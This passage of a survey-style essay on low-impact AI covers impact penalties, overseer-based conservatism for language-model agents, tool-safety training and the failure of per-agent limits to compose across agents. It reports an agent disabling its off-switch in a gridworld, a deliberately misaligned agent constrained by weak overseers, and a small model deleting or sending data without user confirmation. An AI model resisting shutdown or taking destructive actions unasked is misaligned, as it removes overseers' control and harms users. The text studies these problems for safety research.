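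The time horizon matters most for delayed effects. In one of the grids used by Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, discounted by γ = 0.996 per step. Staying on forever then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the penalty is calculated only one step ahead, disabling the switch changes this value by 1, because an agent that waits could still disable the switch at the next step. If the penalty is calculated past the moment of shutdown, the change is 250. The agent using the full method, which looked nine steps ahead, left the switch alone, while the version without a model of the future disabled it. Looking ahead was not enough by itself, because a version that penalized only losses also looked nine steps ahead and still disabled the switch.

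A longer horizon requires predictions about the world and an assumption about what the agent will do in the meantime, which is usually nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump would then have to include the effects of never preparing to land. In a chaotic environment, looking further ahead also makes every action appear to change a great deal. The agent then either does nothing or, with a lower λ, can do real harm that the penalty doesn't separate from ordinary disturbance. They recommended comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, but knew of no method that did so.

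### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states that an agent with an e-mail account and a command line might reach, whereas the states of a small room are easy to count. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive. Recent work on language models avoids the need for a formal definition by using other models to assess impact.

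Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation in this way. The main agent proposes several actions and scores each by its usefulness, U(s, a). A group of overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple checks, also score each action. The system compares these scores with those for a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing, and carries out the action with the highest value of

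U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to predict the future or agree on what is best.

The system also adjusts λ after each action. It observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the rate of violations that the user will tolerate and η is the step size. For example, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, which matches the tolerated rate of one in 20.

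This method replaces the risky search for a fixed λ with a proved limit on average loss, which holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on a modified set of software repair tasks, weak overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In text-based games designed to measure unethical behaviour, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. In both tests, the violation rates closely matched the targets.

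Unlike a frame rule, the guarantee limits how often bad outcomes occur over a long run, but not what any one action may change. If the one violation in 20 deletes a company's only backup, the system has still met its target. Someone also has to define the loss and notice it promptly, because harm that appears months later won't raise λ in time. The baseline action has to be safe too, since the agent falls back on it when λ is high.

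Another approach is to train the model to be careful. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which each tool has a declared footprint and a label for its effect. They label sending an e-mail as destructive, like deleting data, because although the mailbox only gains a message, the recipients have read it. That label depends on counting the recipients as part of the state. Before training, one small model deleted or sent things without the user's confirmation 94 times in the main test.

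Directly lowering the probability of bad calls, a kind of penalty on particular mistakes rather than on change in general, added nothing to what the models learned from examples of good behaviour. Those examples raised one model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, but the habit of asking before a destructive action carried over only partly to new tools. Models that hadn't seen the effect labels had learned to ask based on the names of the tools.

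### Whether limits can be combined

The frame rule lets a prover verify two pieces of work separately and then combine the results. Penalties assessed separately, however, can be too low for the combined effect. Suppose a storeroom has two doors and ten shelves, and reaching each shelf is an auxiliary goal. Agent A leaves an immovable crate in front of one door, and agent B leaves one in front of the other. Each agent assessed alone has a penalty of 0, because every shelf is still reachable through the other door. Together, the crates make all ten shelves unreachable, so the fraction in the penalty is 10/10 = 1. A limit of 0.1 on each agent's penalty would have permitted both crates.

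The order of assessment makes a difference. If B acts after A, and we compare its action with the state A left behind, then A pays 0 and B pays 1, so the limit stops B. For relative reachability this works in general, as long as the world changes only through the agents' actions. If s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are the successive states, then

d(sₙ; s₀) ≤ d(s₁; s₀) + d(s₂; s₁) + … + d(sₙ; sₙ₋₁).

The total loss never exceeds the sum of the separate charges. Limiting each action's charge to 0.1 does not limit the total to 0.1, because ten actions could use up everything. To limit the total, the agents could share one budget and subtract each charge from it. The approximate frame rule for physical disturbances requires similar accounting.

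The condition is that each charge must be measured in the state that the earlier actions produced. An agent that passed its assessment alone needs a new one whenever another agent has changed something relevant. A triple in separation logic doesn't expire in this way. If we treat the two doorways as separate resources, the concurrency rule gives

{door 1 clear * door 2 clear} A ‖ B {door 1 blocked * door 2 blocked}.

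This doesn't prevent the agents from closing off the storeroom, but anyone who reads the postcondition can see that they will. Nobody can tell this from two penalties of 0, because they leave out which door each agent blocked.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that actions with a low impact individually might have a large impact together, and proposed a way to use this. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a single low-impact AI would refuse to deflect it because saving the planet is a large change. So they use two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks Bob's coordinate, so her answer has almost no impact. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. Both produce correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme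 fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each then sees that the other is on.

They also list the unwanted version among the known problems, namely that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They reply that designers can make each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. They call this a patch and say it would be very useful to prove that no further problems exist. Indifference may stop AIs from conspiring, but it doesn't help with the storeroom, because an agent that ignores the other crate treats the second door as open and incurs no penalty, just as Alice treats the laser as harmless.

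One alternative is to penalize the agents jointly. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers agents that cause little or no harm alone but do cause harm when they act at the same time. A supervising program has access to the penalty for each combination of actions and applies it to the agents. This handles the two crates, but it makes each agent's best plan depend on the others' plans. The agents can then no longer plan separately, which removes the independence that makes modular reasoning attractive.

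The more recent *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. It shows that two agents may reach a forbidden goal by combining their capabilities even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, one of which requires the other two together. The theorem applies to requirements that depend on what both agents change, such as access to the storeroom. If a requirement concerns only things outside both agents' footprints, and both agents are local, the frame rule guarantees it for the pair. The paper's conclusion that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system is therefore too broad.

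Those requirements have to be checked across the agents together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which also proves that the safety of individual agents doesn't carry over to a group, considers a monitor that reads every agent's context. Such a monitor could treat the group as a single agent. In practice, the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms, and the owner of agent A may be unable to find out that agent B has a crate.
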